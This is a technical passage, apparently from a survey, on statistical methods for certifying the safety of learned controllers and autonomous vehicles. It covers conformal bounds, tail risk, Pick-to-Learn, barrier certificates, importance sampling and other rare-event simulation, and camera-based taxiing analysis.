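
The rank k cannot exceed n, so the evaluator needs at least 19 calibration errors for α = 0.05 and at least 9,999 for α = 0.0001. At these minimum sizes d is the largest error observed, so one badly predicted run can make the study inconclusive.

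Fan and colleagues use absolute errors because they want both upper and lower limits. An evaluator who only wants to establish safety can instead use μ̂(θ) − ρ, which counts only predictions that were too optimistic and usually gives a smaller allowance.

### Results of the surrogate method

Fan and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.05 on simulated systems, including a lane-keeping car steered by a neural network. The table gives the percentage of the parameter space that received each label.

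| System | Requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car on a hill | reach the goal in time | 88.72 | 11.28 | 0.00 |
| Lane keeping | heading error stays within limits | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lane keeping | sideways error settles near zero | 77.23 | 21.97 | 0.80 |
| F-16, level flight | angle of attack at most 35° | 67.18 | 32.81 | 0.00 |
| F-16, pull-up | pitch rate at most 120° per second | 43.52 | 56.09 | 0.40 |
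| F-16, ground avoidance | altitude never below zero | 3.91 | 96.09 | 0.00 |
| Artificial pancreas, two meals | blood glucose at most 15 | 45.45 | 54.55 | 0.00 |
| Artificial pancreas, five meals | blood glucose at most 17 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The "unsafe" figures overstate the danger, because in these experiments the smallest regions counted as unsafe if they contained even one failing run. For ground avoidance, the map of safe and unsafe regions matched direct sampling poorly. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the irregular shape of the true safe region and suggest using more runs per region.

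The pancreas results have a more serious problem, because these experiments used only ten runs per region, against 100 for the cars and the F-16. If half of the ten served for calibration, as the algorithm requires, the allowance would have to be the ⌈6 × 0.95⌉ = 6th smallest of only five errors, so no finite allowance exists at the 95% level. In the five-meal case the method labelled the whole space safe, although direct sampling found 6.6% of it unsafe, more than the 5% that the stated guarantee allows. Fan and colleagues' claim that their method can give the required guarantee with any number of samples holds only if the interval may be infinitely wide.

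### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee is an average over situations, so, like a failure bound for a whole city, it can hold overall and still be wrong for one kind of situation. If 10% of runs are wet, and an interval is right in every dry run but only half of the wet ones, it has 95% coverage overall but 50% in the rain. Fan and colleagues note that coverage for each individual value of θ is a much stronger property and hard to achieve without assumptions about the distribution. Splitting the space helps because each region has its own calibration runs, and the guarantee averages only over situations within that region. However, this requires many simulations. For the car on the hill, the partition that needed the fewest had 364 regions, which at 100 runs each makes at least 36,400 simulations for a problem with two parameters.

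The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. A team that happens to draw 99 easy calibration runs gets an allowance that is too small and uses it for every later prediction. With n = 99 and k = 95, the true coverage is below 95% for about 44% of possible calibration sets. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that holds for the calibration set a team actually has. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new error exceeds the k-th smallest of n is at most ε, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for n − k failures in n runs. For the 95th smallest of 99 errors and δ = 0.05, ε is 9.0% instead of 5%. To get ε below 5% with the same confidence, the team has to use the 98th smallest error.

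Conformal prediction can seem to need less data than counting failures because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With α = 0.001, that guarantee takes 999 calibration runs, about a third of the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. But there is a 37% chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that all 999 runs miss the worst 0.1% of errors, in which case the true error rate is above 0.001.

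When regions are labelled "safe", the average guarantee limits only the probability that a region receives the label and the next run in it then fails. If half of the possible calibration sets would lead to the label, a 5% limit on this joint probability permits a 10% failure rate among the labelled cases. Fan and colleagues claim 95% for every labelled region, which is more than the average guarantee provides. An evaluator can correct this by using the version of the guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ and dividing δ among all the regions tested.

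### How bad the failures are

Two controllers can fail equally often and cause very different amounts of damage. Suppose each keeps a margin of 1 m in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, one breaches the safety distance by 10 cm and the other by 2 m. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, distinguish such cases with measures of tail risk that they take from finance. They define a cost Z = −ρ, so that a large value is bad, and estimate two quantities:

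- The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest cost that Z stays at or below with probability at least β. At β = 0.95 it is −1 m for both controllers.
- The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost in the worst 1 − β of cases. Here it is 0.1 m for one controller and 2 m for the other.

The evaluator estimates upper bounds on both from N independent runs. For the value-at-risk, Cleaveland and colleagues take the sorted costs and read off a higher level, β + c, where

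c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ).

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, c is 0.095, so the bound for β = 0.90 is the 995th smallest of the 1,000 costs. This formula is simple but requires more runs than necessary. For β = 0.95, it gives no finite bound until N reaches about 4,200. The formula for failure-free runs, with ε = 0.05, requires only 59 runs, and the largest of their costs is then a valid bound at 95% confidence.

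The conditional value-at-risk is harder to bound because a rare, very bad run can change an average by any amount. The method therefore requires a known maximum cost, b. It moves a probability of √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) from the lowest costs to b, then averages over the tail. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, it moves 3.9%. In a bound on the worst 10% of cases, b therefore has 39% of the weight in the average, whatever happened in the runs. The bound is informative only if b is not far above the costs that occur.

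Margins also allow a result from a simulator to carry over to a different system. If the two systems' states never differ by more than Δ in matched runs, no margin can fall by more than Δ, and Cleaveland and colleagues prove that

risk of the real system ≤ risk of the simulated system + Δ.

For example, if the simulated value-at-risk is −0.5 m and Δ is 0.3 m, the real value-at-risk is at most −0.2 m, which is still on the safe side. Two controllers also rank the same in reality as in simulation if their simulated risks differ by at least 2Δ. A count of passes and failures does not allow such inferences, because it does not show how many passes would still be passes after a 0.3 m change.

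Finding Δ is the difficult part. One method uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change when its input changes. If each step can magnify an existing difference by 10% and add 1 cm, the limit on Δ is 57 cm after 20 steps and over a kilometre after 100. If a controller provably damps disturbances, Δ does not grow with time, but few learned controllers come with such a proof. Estimating Δ from data requires pairs of runs with the same random disturbances. Two simulators can produce such pairs, but a real vehicle generally cannot. Cleaveland and colleagues also concede that enough real runs to estimate Δ would be enough to estimate the real risk directly.

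They applied the framework to a small racing car that uses a laser scanner to steer through a hallway and to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They report that the controller with the lowest risk in the simpler model also tended to do best on the target system. This supports using simulated tail risk to choose between controllers, which can be done with a much less accurate simulator than estimating absolute risk requires.

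### Guarantees from the training data itself

Every method so far holds some runs back from training, which makes the controller worse when data are scarce. Pick-to-Learn, by Paccagnan and colleagues, uses the same dataset both to train a controller and to certify it. The data are N independent samples of whatever is uncertain, such as recorded sequences of wind gusts.

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set T.
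2. Test the current controller on all samples outside T. If it satisfies the requirement on all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the sample with the worst violation to T, retrain the controller on T alone, and return to step 2.

A controller that needed only a few samples must have passed all the others, although it was not trained on them. Those others are not an ordinary test set, because the procedure chose which samples to leave out, and the bound has to pay for that choice. With k samples in T at the end, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε solves

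(δ/N) Σ (from m = k to N − 1) [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] (1 − ε)⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ = 1.

If 20 of 1,000 samples end up in T, ε is 3.6% at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% raises ε only to 5.5%. A designer who trained on 800 samples and tested on the other 200 could claim, at 95% confidence, 1.5% if none of the 200 failed and 3.8% if three did. Pick-to-Learn therefore does not always give the smaller bound, but it lets the designer use every sample to improve the controller.

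The bound comes from the scenario approach, a theory of designs that satisfy a requirement on a finite set of sampled cases. Its central result relates the risk that a design fails the requirement in a new case to the number of sampled cases that determined the design. Many learning algorithms lack a property that this result requires. Pick-to-Learn supplies it by controlling which data the algorithm receives, so the designer can use any algorithm, including neural-network training.

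An extended version can stop before every remaining sample passes, for example after a fixed number of rounds. It then counts the samples outside T that still fail and adds that number to k. A designer can also record the controller after each of up to N rounds and keep the one with the lowest bound. That bound remains valid, but its confidence drops from 1 − δ to 1 − Nδ. With N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the confidence is still 99.9%.

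The designer must be able to replay each sample against each new controller. This is possible with recorded wind gusts if there is a model of the aircraft, but generally not with recorded drives, because other road users would have reacted differently to a different controller. Repeated retraining also takes time, though Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the early training sets are small and each new controller can start from the previous one.

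PAC-Bayes bounds are an older way to train and certify on the same data. They apply to a probability distribution over controllers, from which the system draws one at random. The designer fixes a starting distribution before seeing the data, and the bound on the expected loss grows as the trained distribution moves away from it. For losses between 0 and 1, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, a common version adds 0.06 to the observed average loss even if training leaves the distribution unchanged. Paccagnan and colleagues note that choosing a good starting distribution often requires setting aside some of the data.

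### How a guarantee per step decays

A margin for a complete run covers a fixed duration, such as 60 seconds, and implies nothing about the 61st. Some methods instead bound the risk of a single step and multiply. If each step is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, given that all earlier ones were, then K steps are safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᴷ.

With ε = 0.001 and K = 1,000, the bound is 0.37. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. To keep the bound at 0.99 over that time, ε must be about 0.00001.

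Barrier certificates weaken in a similar way. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is never negative, is at most η at every permitted starting state, and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most η + cT. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) presents software that learns such a function from observed transitions between states. In a simple one-dimensional example, η was 0.006 and c was 0.004, which certified a safety probability of about 93% over 15 steps. With the same values, the certified safety probability falls to zero by 249 steps.

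The software took 94 minutes to certify a safety probability of 53.66% over only five steps for a neural-network-controlled car overtaking another. Direct simulation from selected starting states gave roughly 95% to 100% across the benchmarks. Some of the gap arises because the certificate covers every starting state in a region while the simulations cover only a few, but much of it is probably due to a loose bound. Casablanca and colleagues say that, on two of the benchmarks, they certified safety only for the model estimated from the data. A statement about the true system needs an additional allowance for estimation error, which would lower the figures further.

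If a system's true risk of failure at every step is at least some fixed positive amount, however small, the system will eventually fail with probability 1. A guarantee for all future time is possible only if the system can reach a state in which it can no longer fail.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, build on this observation by looking for a robust invariant set, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. Under their assumptions, they prove that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if such a set exists. Their method computes the set from the equations of motion and the range of possible disturbances, without sampling. It then uses sampled disturbances to derive a lower bound of (1 − ε)ᴷ on the probability that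 the system reaches the set within K steps and stays safe on the way. K now counts only the steps until arrival, and the guarantee holds for all time afterwards.

The bound on K comes from a second function, h, which is positive only at safe states. Outside the invariant set, h must grow by at least a factor γ > 1 at each step. If h starts at β or more and cannot exceed H there, the system must arrive within ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1 steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. For γ = 1.1 and H/β = 2, that is eight steps. The scenario approach gives the number of disturbance samples that suffices for a function with m adjustable coefficients:

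M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

The implementation adds one coefficient. A full fourth-degree polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, which makes 16 in total, so the formula gives 1,528 samples when ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001.

In the first example, a two-dimensional system that must stay inside a circle, the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the circle. The method extended the certified region to 87%, but the guaranteed probability falls further out, from 0.97 for states that need at most one step to 0.86 for five and 0.63 for 15. For one starting state, it certified a probability of 0.9409, or 0.97², for all time. An earlier method with the same ε gives 0.97ᴷ over K steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps. In all nine benchmarks, the region certified at 0.8 or better was larger than the region that two worst-case methods could certify. In a predator–prey example, the single-step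 requirement held in more than 99.6% of simulated cases against a guaranteed 97%, so the certificates are still conservative.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Wu and colleagues need the exact equations of motion and a known, limited range of disturbances, and their implementation accepts only polynomial equations. That excludes a car with an ordinary neural detector unless someone first replaces the detector with a polynomial model and an error range. The disturbances must also be independent from one step to the next, but glare from a low sun lasts for many steps. An engineer could include a blinded camera among the possible disturbances, but the invariant set would then contain only states that remain safe however long the blindness lasts. It might include a car parked off the road, but would not include one at motorway speed.

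## Simulation experiments that look for rare failures

A simulator can run a neural detector's own code, so it doesn't need an equation for the detector, unlike the certificates of Wu and colleagues. It also lets evaluators observe crashes without anyone being hurt. But the worst failures are as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road, so an evaluator who draws runs from the operating distribution D may never see one. Rare-event methods change the distribution inside the simulator to make failures common, then correct the result for the change.

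### The relative error of a small probability

A margin of error of ±0.001 is useless when the failure probability p is one in a million. The useful measure for rare failures is the relative error, which is the standard error of the estimate divided by p. The share of failures among n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its relative error is

√((1 − p) / (pn)).

Estimating a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.1²), or about 10⁸ runs. At one second per run, that is 3.2 years of computing. When p is small, the relative error is nearly 1/√(pn), where pn is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures, however rare they are.

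### Importance sampling

Suppose the evaluator draws runs from another distribution, Q, under which failures are common. Write D(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities of a particular run x under the two distributions. The failure probability is the sum of D(x) over all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ D(x) = Σ Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)], with both sums over failing runs.

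The second sum is the average score of runs drawn from Q, where a passing run scores 0 and a failing run scores its weight, D(x)/Q(x). The evaluator estimates it by adding up the weights of the failing runs and dividing by the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average if every failing run that can occur under D can also occur under Q.

The detector again misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently, but the car now brakes only after two detections. The car crashes if at least nine of the ten frames are misses. The evaluator instead simulates a detector that misses 90% of frames.

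| Misses in ten frames | Probability under D | Probability in the simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.387 | 2.32 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.349 | 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A typical set of 1,000 runs contains 387 crashes with nine misses and 349 with ten. The estimate is

(387 × 2.32 × 10⁻⁸ + 349 × 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰) / 1,000 ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁹,

which is the true value. Its relative error is about 4%, and plain simulation would need roughly 72 billion runs to match that.

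The ideal Q would produce only failing runs, each in proportion to its probability under D. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give p exactly. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, point out that nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p, but practical methods still try to approach it.

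### The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting

A miss rate of 90% was easy to guess for one detector with one adjustable number. A traffic scene can have hundreds, and the cross-entropy method adjusts them automatically. The evaluator chooses a family of distributions and a measure of danger, such as the number of misses or the smallest gap between two cars, and then proceeds as follows:

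1. Draw runs from the current distribution, starting with D.
2. Find the highest level of danger that at least a tenth of the runs reach. If it lies beyond the failure level, use the failure level.
3. Refit the distribution to the runs that reach this level, giving each run its weight D(x)/Q(x).
4. Repeat until the level is failure itself. Then draw a fresh sample from the final distribution and compute the estimate from that sample.

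For the detector, the successive levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 misses. With large samples, the simulated miss rate rises from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.41, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.90.

Multilevel splitting also uses intermediate levels but does not fit a distribution. It writes p as the probability of reaching level 1, times the probability of reaching level 2 from level 1, and so on. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six levels, the estimate of p is 10⁻⁶. For example, the evaluator simulates 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 most dangerous, and makes ten copies of each. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the disturbances so that the copies differ, and rejects any change that takes a run back below the level. If the six rounds were independent, 5,400 runs in each would give a relative error of 10%, using 32,400 runs in total instead of 10⁸. The actual number needed is higher because the copies resemble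 the runs they came from.

Both methods need a measure of danger that rises before the failure, so they help little when a detector works perfectly until a particular pattern on a coat makes it fail completely.

### Searching for failures without estimating their rate

An engineer who wants to fix a car needs examples of crashes more than an exact crash rate. Stanford AI Lab separates three goals: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The 2026 textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and probability estimation as separate topics. Insurers need the probability. The company Valgo sells them loss estimates computed from simulations, because autonomous systems have no history of claims.

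Finding just any failure can be too easy, since an oncoming car can always swerve across the line too late for any driver to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a search for the most likely path to a failure. At each time step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and its reward is the logarithm of their probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so among the paths that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest. One version of the algorithm needs control only of the simulator's random-number generator, so the tested system can remain a black box.

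Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending collisions. They searched simulated encounters between two and three aircraft for near mid-air collisions. They also used a differential version of the method to look for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. They gave the results to the development team, which could use them to improve the design and assess its risks.

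Such a search gives no failure rate, because it does not show how many other failure sequences exist. In the detector example, the most likely crash is one particular sequence with nine misses, which has probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nine other sequences are equally likely, so this one accounts for only a tenth of the total crash probability.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's planning software in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary simulations, the truck never crashed. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

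They also used diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative network is trained on the most dangerous 30% of noise sequences, generates new ones and is trained again. This method caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs. Neither collision percentage measures the truck's safety, because both depend on how strongly the algorithm pushed towards a crash. Only the ordinary simulations bound the collision rate, with p ≤ 0.15% at 95% confidence for this scenario and noise model.

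The diffusion method's rarer collisions were in some ways more useful, because they were more varied and involved noise about as likely as in ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing tended to find one pattern repeatedly and used much less likely noise. Four of the diffusion method's nine collisions were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the other five were failures of the planner. Warner and colleagues also report that a widely used simple driving model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary simulations of the scenario, so finding failures in such a model is weak evidence that a method will work on commercial software.

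### Driving studies from 2018 and 2023

O'Kelly and colleagues were among the first to estimate a rare-event probability for a complete driving system with learned perception. They simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California with the tested car and five others. They randomised the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights in the neural network that drove the other five. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. They used the cross-entropy method to search for a distribution of the random quantities that made dangerous runs common.

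The experiments tested one driving policy that used lidar, a laser range sensor, and another that also used rendered camera images. In scenarios drawn from the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. These scenarios produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For the lidar policy at the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs from the learned distribution gave an estimated probability of a dangerous event of 19.8 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. The same number of ordinary runs gave 20 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of 14.1 × 10⁻⁶.

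This comparison leaves out the simulations used to learn the distribution. For the lidar policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. If the evaluator had used all 600,000 runs for ordinary simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, half that of the accelerated estimate. For the camera policy, learning took only 20,000 simulations before the 50,000 used for the estimate, and the method did save runs.

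In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved a much larger reduction in simulation by changing less of each run. Their simulated traffic follows a model of natural driving almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per time step, and the ratio is 1 whenever the traffic behaves naturally. The weights therefore vary much less than they would if the network altered every step.

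Training this network is difficult because most driving involves no danger, and the network learns nothing from it. The "dense" method discards uneventful moments and joins the remaining ones together. In one comparison, where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

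The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
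| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400 m highway, the car crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of the accelerated runs and 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the ordinary ones. Acceleration made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the number of tests needed only by a factor of 2,100, because crashes in the accelerated runs are weighted unequally. The accelerated tests needed nearly 300 crashes to reach the required precision, while ordinary simulation, which counts every crash equally, needs about 30.

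Feng and colleagues compared the reweighted crash rate from accelerated simulation with the rate from 234 million ordinary runs, and the two agreed. At the reported rate, those ordinary runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could detect a large bias but not one of 10% or 20%. It was even less able to detect bias in the rate of each type of crash.

For the test-track results, a real Lincoln sedan drove on an empty track while its software received virtual traffic. The steering, brakes and computing were therefore real instead of simulated. Nobody can drive 25 million test runs for comparison, so the figures for ordinary testing in the last two rows must come from the estimated crash rates. This means the ratios of 160,000 and 180,000 are correct only if the accelerated estimates are correct.

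### Missed failure regions

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low and still look precise. Suppose a crosswind, measured in standard deviations, pushes a taxiing aircraft too far off the centre line if it reaches 4 from the right or 3 from the left. The true failure probability is 1.38 × 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the left. Suppose also that an evaluator knows only about failures from the right, and so centres the simulated wind at 4. Failures from the left are then at least seven standard deviations from that centre, so 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain none. The estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 44 times too low, with an apparent relative error of 2%.

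Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The error computed from the runs reflects only how much the observed weights vary, so it doesn't account for a failure region that no run reached. More runs from the same distribution make the estimate more stable around the wrong value.

The same thing can happen when the evaluator makes failures too common. If the simulated detector misses 99.99% of frames, it misses all ten frames in nearly every run, and the run ends in a crash. There is a 37% chance that this happens in all of 1,000 runs. In that case the weights are all equal and the apparent error is zero, but the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 9.1 × 10⁻⁹. A high crash rate in the simulation therefore doesn't show that the sampling distribution is good.

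Arief and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a two-dimensional example that has two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell-shaped distribution found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with an apparent error below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two bell-shaped distributions worked well, but someone evaluating a real car does not know how many failure regions there are.

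The driving studies show signs of the same problem. Feng and colleagues also trained their network only on traffic that the network itself controlled. The crash rate rose during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the true rate. For the camera policy, O'Kelly and colleagues' accelerated estimate is below the ordinary one at all four thresholds, for example 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ against 11.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the strictest. Chance could explain this, since the standard errors are large and the thresholds share the same runs, but a partly missed region would produce the same pattern.

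Drawing some runs from D itself is a partial defence. If a tenth of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10. In the crosswind example, 1,000 of the 10,000 runs would be ordinary, and the chance that at least one of them fails from the left is 74%. One such run would have a weight near 10, large enough to raise both the estimate and its apparent error sharply. The defence does not work for a region with probability 10⁻⁶, which 1,000 ordinary runs would almost always miss.

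Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on p. They assume that the failure set is monotone, meaning that if some combination of disturbances causes a failure, so does any combination in which every disturbance is at least as large. A combination must then be safe if none of its disturbances is larger than in some observed safe run. They treat all other combinations as possible failures, and these form a larger set that contains the failure set. A neural network smooths the boundary of this larger set, always erring towards calling a run a failure, and an optimiser finds the most likely points in each part of the set. Importance sampling around all those points estimates the set's probability, which cannot be smaller than p.

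This approach gave consistent upper and lower bounds in a 60-second car-following test with 15 random accelerations of the car ahead. Arief and colleagues calculate that it could determine whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 simulations, which take about 400 seconds of computing, while ordinary simulation would take 3.7 months. However, the tested car used a simple mathematical driving model, and the disturbances were Gaussian. Monotonicity is much harder to defend for a camera. A detector may miss a pedestrian at dusk but detect her again in full darkness, when the headlights are the main source of light. Arief and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover such cases.

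Later work has tried to cover more regions with fewer assumptions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly fits a surrogate model and uses it to search for failures and estimate their probability. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a whole mixture of distributions at once and reports accurate estimates on numerical examples with probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵. The failure rates that matter in aviation are far lower than that.

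The Clopper–Pearson interval applies to counts of passes and failures, so weighted scores need a different confidence bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a two-level guarantee for a finite number of runs. Any such guarantee needs a limit on the weights, because otherwise a single unseen run with an enormous weight could change the answer. The same problem arises with language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even as harmful outputs become more frequent.

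### Whether the simulator is right

Both driving studies checked the accelerated estimate against ordinary simulation in the same virtual traffic. Agreement between the two shows that the reweighting works, but not that the car would crash at that rate on a road. Feng and colleagues argue that their results can represent real-world safety because the traffic model comes from natural driving data, but this assumes that the model matches real traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues are more cautious and say that the estimated probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour.

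Rare-event estimates are unusually sensitive to errors in that distribution. If the detector in the earlier example misses 20% of frames instead of 10%, the crash probability is 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 460 times the original value. An evaluator who assumed the wrong miss rate could run importance sampling perfectly, report a relative error of 4%, and still get the wrong answer.

Traffic models are most reliable for common behaviour, because that is what the data contain. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers to imitate recorded highway traffic, and used an ensemble of networks to represent some of the uncertainty about how people drive. They cite an earlier validation of this kind of model against real traffic on measures such as speed, hard braking, lane changes and collisions. But the recordings show people driving among other people, so they contain no evidence of how drivers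 behave around an autonomous car, which may brake when they do not expect it.

Some causes of failure are missing from the models. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and the other layers of a driving scenario for later work. A crash that needs both rain and a sudden cut-in has probability zero in such a simulator, so no choice of Q can sample it.

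Directly comparing simulated and real failure rates would show whether the simulated rate is right, but it requires the amount of real driving that simulation is meant to avoid. To have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, a real crash rate twice the simulated one, a real test must be long enough for the simulator to predict about nine crashes. At the rate Feng and colleagues found on the 400 m highway, that means 57 million runs, or about 23 million km. Near misses and hard braking are frequent enough to compare over much shorter distances. If their simulated and real rates match, the simulated crash rate becomes more credible, although a simulator can reproduce ordinary near misses and still get the rarest crashes wrong.

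Simulated camera images can introduce another error. O'Kelly and colleagues rebuilt the highway from survey records and satellite images and rendered it with a game engine. This let them test the camera network together with the steering and brakes, but the simulations ran at about one fifteenth the speed of their others. A neural network may also respond differently to rendered textures and shadows than to real ones, and a difference of a few percentage points in its miss rate can change the probability of a rare crash by a large factor.

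Warner and colleagues avoided rendering by adding errors directly to the perceived position of the other vehicle. They chose noise that grows with distance and treated it as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would produce. They did not measure the errors of a real sensor, which they describe as skewed, expensive to characterise and specific to the hardware. They expect a truck whose sensor meets its specification to be at least as safe as the simulated one. That is plausible for errors that vary independently from moment to moment, as in their model, but a smaller error that stays in one direction for several seconds can be more dangerous than a larger one that averages out.

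## Estimates composed from component tests: an aircraft steered by camera

Warner and colleagues had to choose the errors they added to the truck's view of the road. Developers can often measure such errors instead, because they test a network on labelled images before they install it. These tests usually produce a confusion matrix. Engineers usually also have models of the controller and the vehicle, which they can combine with the matrix to calculate the failure probability of the whole system without running it.

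Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues made this calculation in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

### From test images to a Markov chain

TaxiNet takes a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's offset from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. On 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, the average errors were 1.185 m and 7.86°. Boeing named two failures: leaving the taxiway, which means an offset above 8 m, and turning more than 35° from the line, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre from there.

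Păsăreanu and colleagues first divided the possible positions into 15 states by combining five bins for the offset with three for the heading. The offset bins (far left, left, centre, right and far right) are each 3.2 m wide, and the heading bins (left, straight and right) are each about 23° wide. The two failures are extra states that the aircraft cannot leave.

They then counted how often the network's reading fell into each bin for each true bin. These are the counts for heading:

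| True heading | Reading: straight | Reading: left | Reading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. An aircraft that is heading straight gets the reading "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675 and the reading "left" with probability 0.304. A second matrix gives the corresponding probabilities for the offset. In the rest of the calculation, these two matrices replace the camera, the scene it films and the network. Their size depends on the number of bins, so a larger network would be no harder to analyse.

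The controller is a fixed rule that turns each pair of readings into one of three actions:

| Offset reading | Heading reading: straight | Heading reading: left | Heading reading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | go straight on | turn right | turn left |
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight on |
| Right or far right | turn left | go straight on | turn left |

The aircraft model is also a fixed rule. If a centred, straight aircraft turns right, it moves one offset bin to the right and its heading becomes "right". From there, a left turn straightens it, going straight on carries it another bin to the right, and a second right turn takes its heading past 35°.

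The matrices, the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

### The first two steps by hand

The calculation for two control steps can be done by hand. The aircraft starts centred and heading straight. At the centre, the offset reading is "centre" with probability 0.842, "left" with 0.010 and "right" with 0.148. When the heading is straight, the heading reading is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the two readings as independent, so the probability of any pair of readings is the product of their separate probabilities.

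From the controller's table, the aircraft turns right if the readings are "centre" and "left", or if the offset reading is "left" and the heading reading is "straight" or "left":

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

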